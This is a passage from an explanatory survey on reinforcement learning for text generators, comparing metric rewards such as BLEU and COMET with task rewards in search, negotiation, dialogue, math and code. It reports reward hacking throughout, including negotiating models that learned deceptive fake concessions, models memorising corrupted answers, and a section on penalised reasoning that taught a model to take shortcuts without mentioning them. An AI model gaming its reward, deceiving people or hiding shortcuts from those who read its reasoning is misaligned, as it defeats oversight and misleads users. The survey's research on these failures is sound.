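| Round 2 | 31.74 | 70.83 | 38.62 | 69.72 |
| Round 3 | 30.14 | 71.91 | 39.39 | 72.60 |

With the preference reward alone, BLEU fell after the first round while CometKiwi kept rising. With the BLEU term included, both scores rose and ended slightly above those from ordinary cross-entropy training (38.77 BLEU and 71.39 CometKiwi).

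Learned rewards also go out of date, which the repeated retraining addresses. In a first experiment on video subtitles, Li, Yu and colleagues kept the reward model fixed. It could distinguish GPT-4o's translations from those of the untrained translator 99.5% of the time. But as the translator changed, it began to produce outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data, including translations of text that was not in the source, and the reward model scored these highly. A new reward model trained on the translator's latest outputs learns to recognise such outputs.

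With retraining, GPT-4o's average rating of the subtitles rose from 3.26 after the first round to 3.68 after the second, then fell to 3.53 after the third, while the CometKiwi score rose each time. GPT-4o's ratings are not an independent test, because GPT-4o also wrote the strong translations that the reward model was trained to prefer.

GRPO adds another difficulty. It learns only from score differences within a group, but a model that scores each translation separately may give several good ones the same top score. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model that reads the whole group, compares the translations in writing, ranks them and then scores them. They compared it with several other rewards by training the same seven-billion-parameter translator with each. The table shows average results for English into seven European languages, with ratings by a separate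 language model, gpt-oss-120b.

| Reward | BLEURT | Language model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| None (supervised training only) | 57.14 | 65.71 |
| BLEURT | 66.55 | 82.00 |
| CometKiwi | 61.44 | 75.40 |
| Reward model trained on pairs of translations | 56.53 | 64.93 |
| Reward model that scores translations separately in writing | 27.53 | 8.15 |
| Reward model that compares the group | 64.65 | 83.86 |

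BLEURT did well here and showed no sign of the collapse that Yan and colleagues had seen. The stronger starting model or the different algorithm may have helped, but Yang and colleagues did not test either explanation. The two reward models that did worst often accepted English answers when the task required another language, so the translator learned to write in English.

The group model leads BLEURT by less than two points in this table. Its lead was larger on difficult English–Chinese sentences with idioms, slang and technical terms, where the ratings were 84.36 and 81.85. Both leads may be overstated, because the group model learned from one language model's rankings and another language model judged the results. Its design also allows it to give a high score to the best translation in a group when all of them are poor.

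Researchers still use combined rewards. *Retrieve What Helps, Only When It Helps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a translation model to decide when to look up background information, using a reward that combines COMET with a language model's rating.

### Does a lower BLEU score mean a worse translation?

Several of these studies treat falling BLEU as a sign of reward hacking. One objection is that BLEU also falls when a translator finds a good paraphrase, and researchers adopted newer metrics to avoid that penalty. In an example from Shu and colleagues, the reference has "recent scientific achievements", and changing "modern scientific breakthroughs" to "the latest scientific breakthroughs" improves the meaning without adding a matching word. They tested the objection with human judges.

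They fine-tuned translation systems on BLEURT with a loss that raises the probability of the best of ten candidate translations relative to the worst. The table compares the systems before and after fine-tuning. The last two columns show how often a majority of three crowd workers found the new translation better or worse in adequacy (whether it conveys the right meaning) and coverage (whether it leaves anything out).

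| Languages | BLEU | BLEURT | Adequacy: better / worse | Coverage: better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 30.21 → 28.94 | 0.167 → 0.195 | 21% / 19% | 23% / 12% |
| Russian to English | 34.20 → 33.07 | 0.086 → 0.155 | 26% / 19% | 25% / 18% |
| Japanese to English | 28.81 → 20.75 | 0.154 → 0.202 | 26% / 29% | 22% / 20% |

For Japanese, BLEU fell by eight points, yet the workers found the new translations about as good as the old ones. A large fall in BLEU therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large loss of quality.

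The evidence that BLEURT training improved the translations is weaker. The workers judged only 50 sentences for each pair of languages, mostly by comparing them with the reference instead of the source. Across all three pairs, coverage was better in 23% of cases and worse in 17%, a difference of about nine sentences, which could easily be chance. Fluency improved as often as it worsened. Systems trained on smoothed BLEU did at least as well against the same starting systems, with better adequacy in 26% of cases and worse in 16%. In a direct comparison, the workers slightly preferred the BLEURT systems.

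Shu and colleagues also examined 40 translations whose BLEURT scores had risen sharply while their BLEU scores had fallen. They judged 25 to be better than before, 10 about the same and 5 worse. This supports the objection when the metrics disagree strongly, although the researchers were judging their own system.

In other experiments, the fall clearly reflected real damage, because the outputs included a hotel review and a Korean answer to a request for Chinese, which paraphrasing cannot explain. Li, Yu and colleagues' results also suggest that a translator can convey meaning better without losing BLEU, since adding a BLEU term raised BLEU by nine points and CometKiwi slightly.

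Between these extremes, only human judgments can settle the question, and few of the studies collected them. Ye and colleagues inferred reward hacking from the scores. Liu and colleagues had people compare the finished model with the original, but not with the version that lacked the alignment check. That version scored higher than the finished model on xCOMET, a later relative of COMET, but much lower on BLEU. Liu and colleagues attribute its low BLEU score to added material, but length alone cannot explain it, because the untrained model wrote even longer translations and scored higher on BLEU.

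### Why the training metric is a poor judge

Training on a metric raises the score partly by exploiting the metric's errors. Suppose a generator produces two equally good translations of a sentence equally often, and the metric overrates one by five points and underrates the other by five. The errors cancel, so the average score is accurate. Training then makes the overrated translation more common, which raises the average by up to five points although the translations are no better. A second metric with unrelated errors would show no gain on average, but one with similar errors would show some of the gain.

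Liu and colleagues faced this problem when they chose the weight of the alignment check. On their validation data, the MetricX score was best without the check, at −4.38, compared with −5.27 at the weight they finally used, so if they had chosen by MetricX, they would have dropped the check. A second learned metric, xCOMET, would not have revealed the problem, because it was also higher without the check (73.58 compared with 72.53). They chose by BLEU because it was not part of the reward, and BLEU rose from 12.88 without the check to 19.71 with it.

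The same concern applies to headline results. Ye and colleagues rank their models by the average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi, and their reward includes BLEU and COMET. Their seven-billion-parameter model scored 66.27 across eight subject areas, ahead of GPT-4o at 65.54. The 0.73-point lead is small enough that training on two of the three metrics might explain it.

Testing a generator with a different metric from the one it was trained on is not always enough. Yan and colleagues found that metrics built on the same pretrained model tended to move together during training. This happened with BERTScore and BLEURT, which both use BERT, and with COMET and UniTE, which both use a multilingual model. A safer test uses a metric with a different design and different training data, along with human judges who can read the source.

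Like reward models trained on human preferences, the metrics in these experiments score a text and are meant to predict what people would think of it. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that researchers have nonetheless developed the two in near isolation. Fewer than 10% of the citations in either field were to work in the other, and both fields ran into the same problems, such as models that favour long or confident answers.

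Gehrmann supports this by testing CometKiwi on a reward-model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people rated higher. On difficult English-to-Chinese pairs, this three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters was right 86% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-4o. It did much worse on translations into English. When the source was Chinese, it was right 59% of the time, compared with 77% for GPT-4o. Gehrmann also found that a metric trained to judge whether summaries were faithful to their articles agreed with people better than all the large language models tested. Specialised metrics can be strong rewards in their own field, but they do not replace broader reward models everywhere.

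Gehrmann recommends that the two fields share methods and data but keep separate models for training and evaluation, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). A better metric delays this problem because its errors are harder for a generator to find. But when a metric serves as the reward, the result must still be checked with an independent one.

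## What changes when the reward is success at a task?

BLEU, BERTScore and COMET all estimate how good a text is. A task-based reward instead depends only on the result when something else reads the text and acts on it. The generator no longer has to imitate anyone's wording, and some generators trained this way have learned to write search queries that find six times as many relevant articles as the original request. But the reward does not favour readable English either, and in several experiments the English got worse.

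### The loop

Training on a task repeats four steps:

1. The generator samples a text, such as a search query, an offer in a negotiation or a worked answer to a problem.
2. A reader takes the text as input. The reader may be a search engine, another neural network, a person or a checking program.
3. The reader does something with it, such as returning documents, accepting the offer or comparing the answer with a stored one.
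4. A program turns the outcome into a number, and REINFORCE or one of its relatives updates the generator.

Two texts that lead to the same outcome earn the same reward, even if one is fluent and the other is gibberish. Because the reward depends only on how one particular reader reacts, the generator learns what works on that reader, which may not work on others.

### Search queries that suit the engine

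Search was one of the first tasks tested. *Task-Oriented Query Reformulation with Reinforcement Learning* (Nogueira and Cho, 2017) used REINFORCE to train a small network that rewrote queries for Lucene, an open-source search engine. The network chose words from the original query and from articles that a first search had found. The reward was recall, the share of relevant documents that appeared in the top 40 results. The table gives recall in per cent.

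| Task | Original query | Best untrained expansion | Supervised word choice | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the paragraphs under a Wikipedia heading | 43.6 | 45.1 | 45.3 | 47.9 |
| Find the article that answers a quiz clue | 23.4 | 30.5 | 31.1 | 33.7 |
| Find the papers that a given paper cites | 12.9 | 13.2 | 14.0 | 15.1 |

The supervised method learned which words improved the query when added one at a time. REINFORCE scored whole queries, so it could also find words that help only in combination, which may explain why it performed better.

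The rewritten queries were lists of words, not sentences. For example, the query "Daikon Cultivation" gained the words "root seed grow fast-growing Chinese leaves". The queries also included useless words such as "the", because the reward did not penalise them. The choice of words depended on the task. Given the name of a community college in Connecticut, the network trained on quiz clues added proper nouns that might be answers, such as "Tunxis", while the one trained on citations added "library" and "arts center".

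In *Ask the Right Questions*, Buck, Bulian and colleagues (2017) let the generator write whole questions. The generator began as a translation model that they had taught to paraphrase English. The reader was BiDAF, a neural network that picks an answer out of search results. The reward was the word overlap (F1) between BiDAF's answer and the correct one. They tested the generator on clues from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, reduced to lower-case keywords.

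| What BiDAF received | F1 of its answers |
|---|---|
| The original clue | 34.6 |
| One rewrite, before REINFORCE | 31.0 |
| One rewrite, after REINFORCE | 36.8 |
| 20 rewrites before REINFORCE, with a trained network choosing the answer | 42.9 |
| 20 rewrites after REINFORCE, with a trained network choosing the answer | 45.6 |

REINFORCE improved single rewrites by 5.8 points, but most of the rise from 34.6 to 45.6 came from asking 20 times and choosing among the answers. That method reached 42.9 without REINFORCE. *Learning to Coordinate Multiple Reinforcement Learning Agents for Diverse Query Reformulation* (2018) later used several rewriters and chose the result by a learned weighted vote.

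One clue described the count who influenced Gandhi and wrote *War and Peace*. Before training with REINFORCE, the generator rewrote it as "Who influenced count wrote war?" Afterwards it wrote "What is name gandhi gandhi influence wrote peace peace?", and 99.8% of its rewrites began with "What is name". A companion paper, *Analyzing Language Learned by an Active Question Answering Agent* (Buck, Bulian and colleagues, 2018), gives more examples. A clue about the state that contains the Cleveland Peninsula became "What is name is cleveland peninsula state northwest state state?"

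These rewrites are poor English, but they resemble techniques that search engines have used for decades. Repeating an informative word gives it more weight, and using the singular makes it match more forms. The generator also turned "dense" into "densey", which isn't a word but could still help because BiDAF also processes words letter by letter. The generator got worse at paraphrasing ordinary captions, falling from 11.4 to 8.6 BLEU, while BiDAF got better at answering the generator's questions.

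The gains have since become much larger. *DeepRetrieval* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used PPO with a KL penalty to train Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with three billion parameters, on two live medical search engines. Each request described the patients, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome of interest. The model wrote some reasoning and then a query. The reward fell in steps from 5 points for a query that found at least 70% of the relevant documents to −3.5 for one that found fewer than 5%. The table gives recall among the top 3,000 results, in per cent.

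| Source of the query | PubMed (articles) | ClinicalTrials.gov (trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The request itself | 10.4 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5 before training | 6.6 | 6.1 |
| GPT-4o | 17.6 | 16.3 |
| A larger model trained on reference queries | 24.7 | 32.1 |
| Qwen2.5 after PPO | 65.1 | 63.2 |
| The same, trained without written reasoning | 51.9 | 53.3 |

The model trained on reference queries had seven billion parameters. GPT-4o wrote the queries and people annotated them. The model's low scores suggest that the queries were not very good, which would limit any model that imitates them but not one trained with a reward based on recall.

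Many of the learned queries are easy to read. For a request about desmopressin, a drug that can reduce bleeding in surgery, the model's query required the drug's other name (DDAVP), one of four related terms, and the phrase "Randomized Controlled Trial". The request did not mention the type of study, so the model had probably learned that the relevant documents are usually reports of such trials.

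In a separate experiment with BM25, a standard keyword-ranking formula, the model had to find evidence about the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed." Searching with the original claim returned pages about unemployment. The trained model wrote a strange logical expression that contained the name "Ron Dennis" four times, and the article about him came first. This generator was much stronger than the one in Buck and colleagues' experiment eight years earlier, but it had also learned to repeat the important words.

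### Bargaining for points

Strange wording may be a problem when a model writes to a person rather than a search engine. Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained a model to negotiate in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each side had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

They first trained the model with cross-entropy on 5,808 negotiations between people. The model then negotiated against a frozen copy of itself and was trained with REINFORCE, with the points it won as the reward. They also tested a look-ahead method that needs no further training. In this method, the model drafts ten messages, simulates five continuations of the conversation after each, and sends the message with the best average result. The table shows the model's average score followed by its partner's.

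| Model | Against the cross-entropy model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 5.4 – 5.5 | 4.7 – 5.8 | 76.5% |
| REINFORCE | 7.1 – 4.2 | 4.3 – 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Cross-entropy with look-ahead | 7.3 – 5.1 | 5.2 – 5.4 | 72.1% |
| REINFORCE with look-ahead | 8.3 – 4.2 | 4.6 – 4.2 | 57.2% |

REINFORCE raised the model's score by 1.7 points against the partner it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people. The model made slightly better deals with people (6.4 points, up from 6.2), but fewer of them. Models trained this way often repeated the same demand in new words. The practice partner tended to give in to this, but people often preferred to walk away with nothing.

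The models that used look-ahead after REINFORCE also often opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. In the human negotiations, a message that began this way usually ended the conversation, so the simulated partner seldom objected, but people found it frustrating. Another tactic did work on people. The model would show interest in an item worth nothing to it, then give the item up as a supposed concession. It learned this deception without being programmed to, because doing so won points.

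The model's English changed only a little. Its perplexity on people's messages rose from 5.47 to 5.86, and part of that rise may reflect different bargaining rather than worse language. Lewis and colleagues probably limited the change by making one cross-entropy update on the human negotiations after every four REINFORCE updates, and by keeping the practice partner frozen. They froze it because, when both models learned, the models' language diverged from human language.

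### Guessing a picture

*Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Das, Kottur and colleagues, 2017) trains both agents in a conversation. A questioner that sees only a caption has to identify a picture by asking questions of an answerer that can see it. After each answer, the questioner predicts a vector that describes the picture. Both agents receive a reward equal to how much closer the prediction moved to the picture's true vector, so an exchange that makes the prediction worse earns a negative reward.

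In a small test world, the agents started with no language. There were 64 "pictures", each with one of four shapes, one of four colours and one of four styles, and the questioner had to name two of a picture's attributes. The questioner could use three symbols and the answerer four. The agents learned with tabular Q-learning, a simpler method that stores an estimated value for each possible action. They invented a working code in which the questioner used X to ask about colour and the answerer replied 1 for purple.

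The code worked as a real conversation only because the vocabulary was small. When the answerer had 64 or more symbols, it ignored the questions and used one symbol for each whole picture. This earns full reward, but nobody else could understand the code.

For photographs, Das and colleagues therefore began with cross-entropy training on human conversations and then used REINFORCE. *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models* (2017) explains that the standard score is the percentage of candidate pictures that the questioner ranks below the right one. The agents trained with REINFORCE did significantly better than those trained with cross-entropy alone. They also talked about different things, because the questioner had adapted to what the answerer was good at. For one photograph, the cross-entropy questioner asked what the people were wearing, and the answerer replied that they were too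 far away to tell. The REINFORCE questioner asked whether there were any trees, which the answerer could see.

### Language drift and its remedies

Language drift is the gradual loss of ordinary grammar or word meaning when a generator is trained only for task success. The reward allows this because it depends only on how the reader reacts to the text. When two wordings work equally well, like "past" and "passed" in the directions to the station, the expected update favours neither. But individual updates still shift the probabilities, and there is no reference text to pull them back towards ordinary English. If the odd wording works slightly better, as "gandhi gandhi" did, training favours it.

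When the listener is trained too, the meanings of words can also change. Suppose the speaker starts saying "blue" for red things and "red" for blue things, and the listener learns to interpret them that way. The pair succeeds as often as before, but a person who joins the conversation will pick the wrong object.

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguishes three kinds of drift. In structural drift, the text stops being grammatical, as in Buck and colleagues' rewrites. In semantic drift, words lose their usual meanings, as in the red and blue example. In pragmatic drift, the sentences are fluent and accurate, but the trained listener draws conclusions from them that a person would not.

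The remedies address different kinds of language drift. In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) studied a game in which one agent translated a French caption into English and another translated the English into German. The reward depended only on the German, and the agents got better at the game while their English moved away from normal English. Lee and colleagues then added a reward for English that a language model finds probable. This protects grammar, but a fluent sentence about the wrong thing can also score well. They therefore added a requirement that the English sentence identify the picture the caption described, which ties its words to their meaning. Combining the two gave the best results for both the game and the English.

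Lazaridou and colleagues prevented structural drift by limiting what training could change. Their speaker had to describe a picture so that a listener could pick it out. An ordinary language model, which stayed fixed, proposed several sentences, and the task reward trained the speaker only to choose among them. People understood this speaker better than speakers trained in other ways. However, this method can produce only sentences that the fixed model proposes, and the speaker and listener can still come to use ordinary sentences in ways that only they understand.

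Current systems rely mostly on a strong pretrained model and sometimes on a KL penalty. Both keep the text close to an earlier model's, but neither measures whether a listener other than the training partner would understand it.

### Rewards for long conversations in 2026

In a negotiation of a few turns, one score at the end may be enough. In longer conversations, it is hard to tell from that score which turns helped. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, trained models for social situations that last 10 to 20 turns, such as asking a reluctant colleague for a favour. They combined a reward for the final outcome with a smaller reward for every turn.

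For the turn reward, a language model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria for each of six qualities, including progress towards the goal, care for the relationship and coherence. It then checks which criteria the turn meets. Rapport counts more early in a conversation, and progress counts more in the middle. The reward is only partly task-based because some criteria judge the text itself.

They trained with PPO because its critic can estimate how well a particular conversation is going. By the fifth turn, one conversation may be close to agreement while another has turned into a quarrel. According to their analysis, GRPO compares both with the same group average, which makes the updates noisier.

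The table shows results from one benchmark with Qwen2.5-7B as the conversation partner. A language model scored how far the trained model achieved its goal (in per cent) and how the relationship changed (higher is better).

| Starting model | Goal: before → after | Relationship: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 33.5 → 43.3 | 23.5 → 28.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.2 → 47.7 | 13.6 → 18.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3 → 50.2 | 21.7 → 31.2 |
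| Gemma-3-4B | 22.0 → 42.4 | −10.6 → 10.6 |

Both scores rose for every model, so the models did not simply push harder, as Lewis and colleagues' negotiators had. The comparison with other methods supports scoring individual turns. Starting from Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier method that uses only the final outcome scored 31.6% on the goal, slightly below the untrained model. A method that optimises each turn separately scored 41.2%, close to the new method's 43.3%. But the partners in these tests were all language models, and Lewis and colleagues' negotiator also looked much better until it was tested with people.

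### Answers that a program can check

In the main large-scale use of task-based rewards today, a model works on a problem without a conversation partner. It writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named this "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". They used PPO and gave a fixed reward for correctly answering a mathematics problem or following an instruction that a program can verify, and no reward otherwise.

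In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied GRPO directly to a large pretrained model, without first training it on worked reasoning. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and in the right format. On a 2024 mathematics competition for strong secondary-school students, the model's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. They avoided neural reward models for these problems because a generator can learn to exploit such models.

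A binary reward is crude, but unlike a score for likeness to a reference, it gives full credit to any correct method. Jiang and colleagues saw this benefit when they trained a three-billion-parameter coding model to write database queries, rewarding it for retrieving the right data. The model answered 74.9% of the questions in one test set correctly, compared with 66.9% after cross-entropy training on human-written queries with added reasoning from GPT-4o. On a harder set, the scores were 49.0% and 46.2%. Training some models for the harder set required a small extra reward for any query that ran without an error, because correct results were too rare at the start.

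### What happens to the reasoning that nobody scores

The checker scores only the answer, but REINFORCE and GRPO give the same advantage to every token in the response, including the reasoning. If a model makes two mistakes that cancel out, its faulty reasoning gets the same credit as a sound proof. Over many different problems, sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often, so training favours it on average. With only a few problems, the model can memorise the answers and earn the reward almost regardless of its reasoning.

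Rahman and colleagues observed both outcomes when they trained models on eight mathematics problems. A Qwen model already trained on a lot of mathematics took 302 steps to come close to its highest training reward, and its accuracy on a separate test rose by 29.7 points. A Llama model took 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. Models that learned as quickly as the Llama model often gave correct answers after reasoning that did not support them. Training the Llama model beforehand on full worked reasoning helped, but training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not.

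The model's reasoning can get longer or shorter during training. Guo and colleagues' model wrote longer and longer reasoning as it improved. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write search queries, and its reasoning began to shrink after about 50 steps. For some requests, it skipped reasoning altogether. They suggest that reasoning helped the model try varied queries early on and became unnecessary once it had found a good pattern. Without any reasoning, the model got stuck writing very long queries that repeated phrases such as "ovarian atrophy".

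Reasoning can also drift away from ordinary language. Guo and colleagues' first model mixed languages within a solution. For the next version, they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered accuracy, so mixing languages apparently hadn't hurt the answers and may have helped.

Scoring the reasoning directly can teach a model to hide a shortcut instead of avoiding it. Suppose a model gets a reward of 1 for passing a check. It passes 50% of the time if it solves the task honestly and 90% of the time if it takes a shortcut, and it loses 0.5 whenever its reasoning mentions the shortcut. The average reward is then 0.5 for the honest method, 0.4 for a shortcut that the reasoning mentions, and 0.9 for one that it doesn't.

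*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Written reasoning may be a poor guide to how a model reached its answer even when the reward ignores it, and penalising its content can make it less reliable.

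### Readers that make mistakes

The reader's response can also make the reward noisy. Suppose a negotiating partner accepts the same offer 70% of the time, and the reward is 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal. Identical messages then earn different rewards, with a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A baseline cannot remove this noise, because it comes from the partner's reply and not from the choice of message. Averaging the outcome over several replies reduces it but requires more conversations.

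Random mistakes by a checker do less harm than one might expect. Suppose the generator answers correctly with probability q, and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability a and rejects a correct one with probability b. The expected reward is

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + (1 − a − b)q

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.25, the gradient points in the same direction as it would with a perfect checker but is 0.7 times as large, so the model learns toward the same goal more slowly.

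This holds only if the mistakes do not depend on what the generator writes. If the stored answer to a problem is wrong, the checker rewards the same wrong answer every time, and the model can learn it. Rahman and colleagues introduced this kind of error by corrupting the stored answers, and some of their models memorised the wrong answers.

A generator can also learn a flawed strategy that earns reward on many inputs. Buck and colleagues found that theirs could settle on producing the same meaningless question for every clue. This still earned a reasonable reward, because BiDAF can often find a plausible answer in the search results without using the question. A bonus for varied output usually prevented this. A similar flaw in programming would be a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs without solving the problem.

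It is sometimes unclear whether a generator is doing the task or exploiting the reward. When Jiang and colleagues trained a model to write search queries for passages that answer a question, it often guessed the answer and put it in the query. Given a question about New York's population in 2020, such a model might search for "8 million". The reward counts passages that contain the correct answer, so a good guess raises it. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the model did this in 41.5% of queries according to the paper's main text, or 56.9% according to its appendix.

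To measure the effect, they had another language model remove the guessed answers and ran the searches again. Most of the improvement on TriviaQA disappeared, but performance on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into Google, stayed fairly strong. A correct guess helps a user find supporting evidence, but a wrong one tends to bring up passages that contain the same wrong answer, and a user who does not know the answer may not notice.

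## How do metric rewards and task rewards compare on the same generator?

A translation model trained on BLEU and a coding model trained on test results differ in much more than their rewards. To isolate the effect of the reward, researchers have to train the same generator with different rewards and change nothing else. Few studies do this fully. In those that come close, the rewarded score usually rises, but sometimes a measure left out of the reward gets much worse.

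### Summaries that must answer questions

Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues (2019) ran one of the most direct comparisons in *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models*. They started with a summariser trained with cross-entropy on CNN and Daily Mail articles and trained it further with self-critical REINFORCE. One version used only ROUGE-L as the reward. Others combined ROUGE-L with a question-answering program's accuracy and the probability it gave to the correct answers. They made each question by hiding a name in a sentence from the article, and the program had to recover the name from the summary alone.

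Three English speakers rated summaries of 50 articles on a scale from 1 to 10. The third column shows the average probability of the correct answer as a percentage.

| Training | ROUGE-L | Correct answer | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 37.44 | 40.12 | 7.07 | 5.82 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.60 | 37.90 | 2.14 | 5.48 |
| Questions and ROUGE-L, equal weights | 38.33 | 41.01 | 5.94 | 6.34 |
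| Questions and ROUGE-L, fitted weights | 37.94 | 41.39 | 6.96 | 6.21 |

The ROUGE-L reward produced the highest ROUGE-L score, but the summaries became nearly unreadable and less useful for answering questions. The question-answering rewards improved relevance and raised ROUGE-L slightly. A question-answering program trained on ordinary text probably needs fairly ordinary text to find an answer, so rewarding its success would discourage gibberish.

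Cross-entropy made up half the loss in the question versions. The ROUGE version followed the setup of Paulus and colleagues, which gave cross-entropy a weight of only 0.0016. If Scialom and colleagues kept that weight, some of the difference in readability comes from cross-entropy rather than the reward.

The questions come from the article, so this part of the reward needs no reference summary. When Scialom and colleagues also trained on the test articles without their references, relevance rose to 6.80.

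### Translations written for a classifier

In *Machine Translation for Machines*, Tebbifakhr, Bentivogli and colleagues (2019) trained a translation model to produce input for an English sentiment classifier. The classifier labelled German and Italian tweets as positive or negative based on their translations, and the reward was the probability it gave to the correct label. One version used REINFORCE with a single sample per tweet, while the other drew five samples and trained on the one with the highest reward.

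| Translator | German: classifier's F1 | Italian: classifier's F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on the task | 83.2 | 81.6 | – |
| REINFORCE | 83.7 | 82.8 | Up by 0.83 (German) and 1.37 (Italian) |
| Best of five samples | 84.4 | 84.5 | Close to zero |

The best-of-five version nearly matched the 85.1 that the classifier achieved on human-written English versions of the tweets. But it had stopped translating and had, in effect, learned to classify the tweets itself. It turned positive tweets into sentences such as "It's good!" or "I'm grateful", and negative ones into "I'm sorry".

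Plain REINFORCE did less damage, probably because it learned little from the reward. Its average reward stayed flat for Italian and fell slightly for German. Tebbifakhr and colleagues suspect that its gains came from further training on tweets. They did not train a version on BLEU, so the experiment shows how a task reward can affect translation quality, but not how well the classifier would have done with translations from a BLEU-trained model.

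### One review, three translations

Metric and task rewards can disagree, for example on a translated product review. Suppose the reference translation is "this phone is not bad at all and the battery lasts ten hours". The table gives BLEU scores against this reference and the probability that a sentiment classifier calls each text positive. These probabilities are invented but plausible.

| Translation | Faithful? | BLEU | Task reward |
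|---|---|---|---|
| this phone is great and the battery lasts two hours | No | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| this phone is not at all bad and the battery lasts ten hours | Yes | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| i like this phone and it runs for ten hours | Yes | 0 | 0.97 |

The first translation gets the battery life badly wrong, but the classifier can label it correctly without that fact. The second is accurate, but the word "bad" causes the classifier to mislabel it. The third is an accurate paraphrase that shares no three-word sequence with the reference.

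Adding the two rewards makes things worse here. The translations' totals are 1.27, 0.99 and 0.97, so training would favour the first, which is the only wrong one. A question such as "How long does the battery last?" would reveal the error, because only the first translation gives the wrong answer. Combining rewards helps only if at least one of them detects the error.

### Code: likeness to a patch or passing tests

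Suppose the correct fix for a bug is the line `if x > 0`. The line `if 0 < x` means the same, while `if x >= 0` is wrong when x is zero. Python's standard tool for comparing text doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length. It scores the equivalent line 0.50 and the wrong one 0.94. A test with x = 0 would catch the error, but both lines would pass a test suite without that case. *CodeRL* (2022), an early method for training on unit tests, cites evidence that similarity between tokens is a very poor indicator of whether a program works.

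Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, nevertheless used this comparison tool as a reward, because running the tests for many real software projects is expensive and often impractical. They used GRPO to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to fix reported bugs. They gave badly formatted answers a reward of −1 and every other answer a reward equal to its similarity to the patch the project's developers had accepted.

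Wei and colleagues then used tests to measure success on 500 real problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Given the files that needed changing and one attempt at each problem, the trained model fixed 34.8% of the problems, while a version with supervised training fixed 29.6%. The original model fixed 5.4%, largely because only 12.2% of its answers had the right format. An overlap reward can therefore improve a task outcome that it doesn't measure. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that it may also discourage correct fixes that look different from the developers' own.

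*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compares two rewards on one model with 14 billion parameters. One measures the textual overlap between the model's patch and the developers' patch, and the other uses a language model's judgement of how similar the two patches are. The paper reports that when the model worked from files retrieved by a search, the share of problems it fixed rose from 38.8% to 41.2% with the overlap reward and to 42.3% with the judge reward. When the model was given the correct files, the share rose from 41.7% to 42.6% and 43.0%, respectively. The judge reward did better both times, but only by 1.1 and 0.4 percentage points.

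Neither study trained the same model on test results. *Kimi-Dev* (2025) did reward test results and reached 60.4% on the benchmark, compared with 41.0% for Wei and colleagues' full system. But the two systems used different starting models and procedures for producing a fix, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the reward.

Test results are also imperfect rewards. *R2E-Gym* (2025) examined model-written tests for choosing among proposed fixes. On most problems, fewer than a fifth of the tests distinguished good fixes from bad ones. On a small share of problems, up to a tenth of the tests passed wrong fixes and failed correct ones. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) compared training on the projects' original tests with training on strengthened ones. The results suggest that the original tests reward behaviour that carries over less well to new problems.

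### Does partial credit help?

A program that passes nine of ten tests gets no credit under an all-or-nothing reward, but a pass-rate reward gives it credit for the share of tests it passed. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared the two on the same models. The pass-rate reward sped up early learning, but the advantage faded. By the end, it gave slightly better results with one attempt per problem and worse results with many attempts. The models solved largely the same problems under both rewards.

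One possible reason is that a program that passes nine tests is not always close to a solution. It may handle the easy cases with a method that can never handle the rest.

Partial credit seems more important when full success is very rare. Wei and colleagues tried a reward of 1 for reproducing the developers' patch exactly and 0 for anything else. The average reward was still about zero at the end of training, and the model fixed fewer bugs than when the reward was graded by similarity to the patch. *Think2SQL* (2025) describes a similar problem with small models that write database queries. These models often get no reward when only an exactly right query counts.

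One of its partial rewards compares the query's result table with the correct one only by size. If the correct result has ten rows, a query that returns eight rows gets a reward of 0.8, and a query that returns ten wrong rows gets the full 1. This reward gives the model something to learn from early in training, but it needs to be combined with a term that checks the table's contents.

### References against judges

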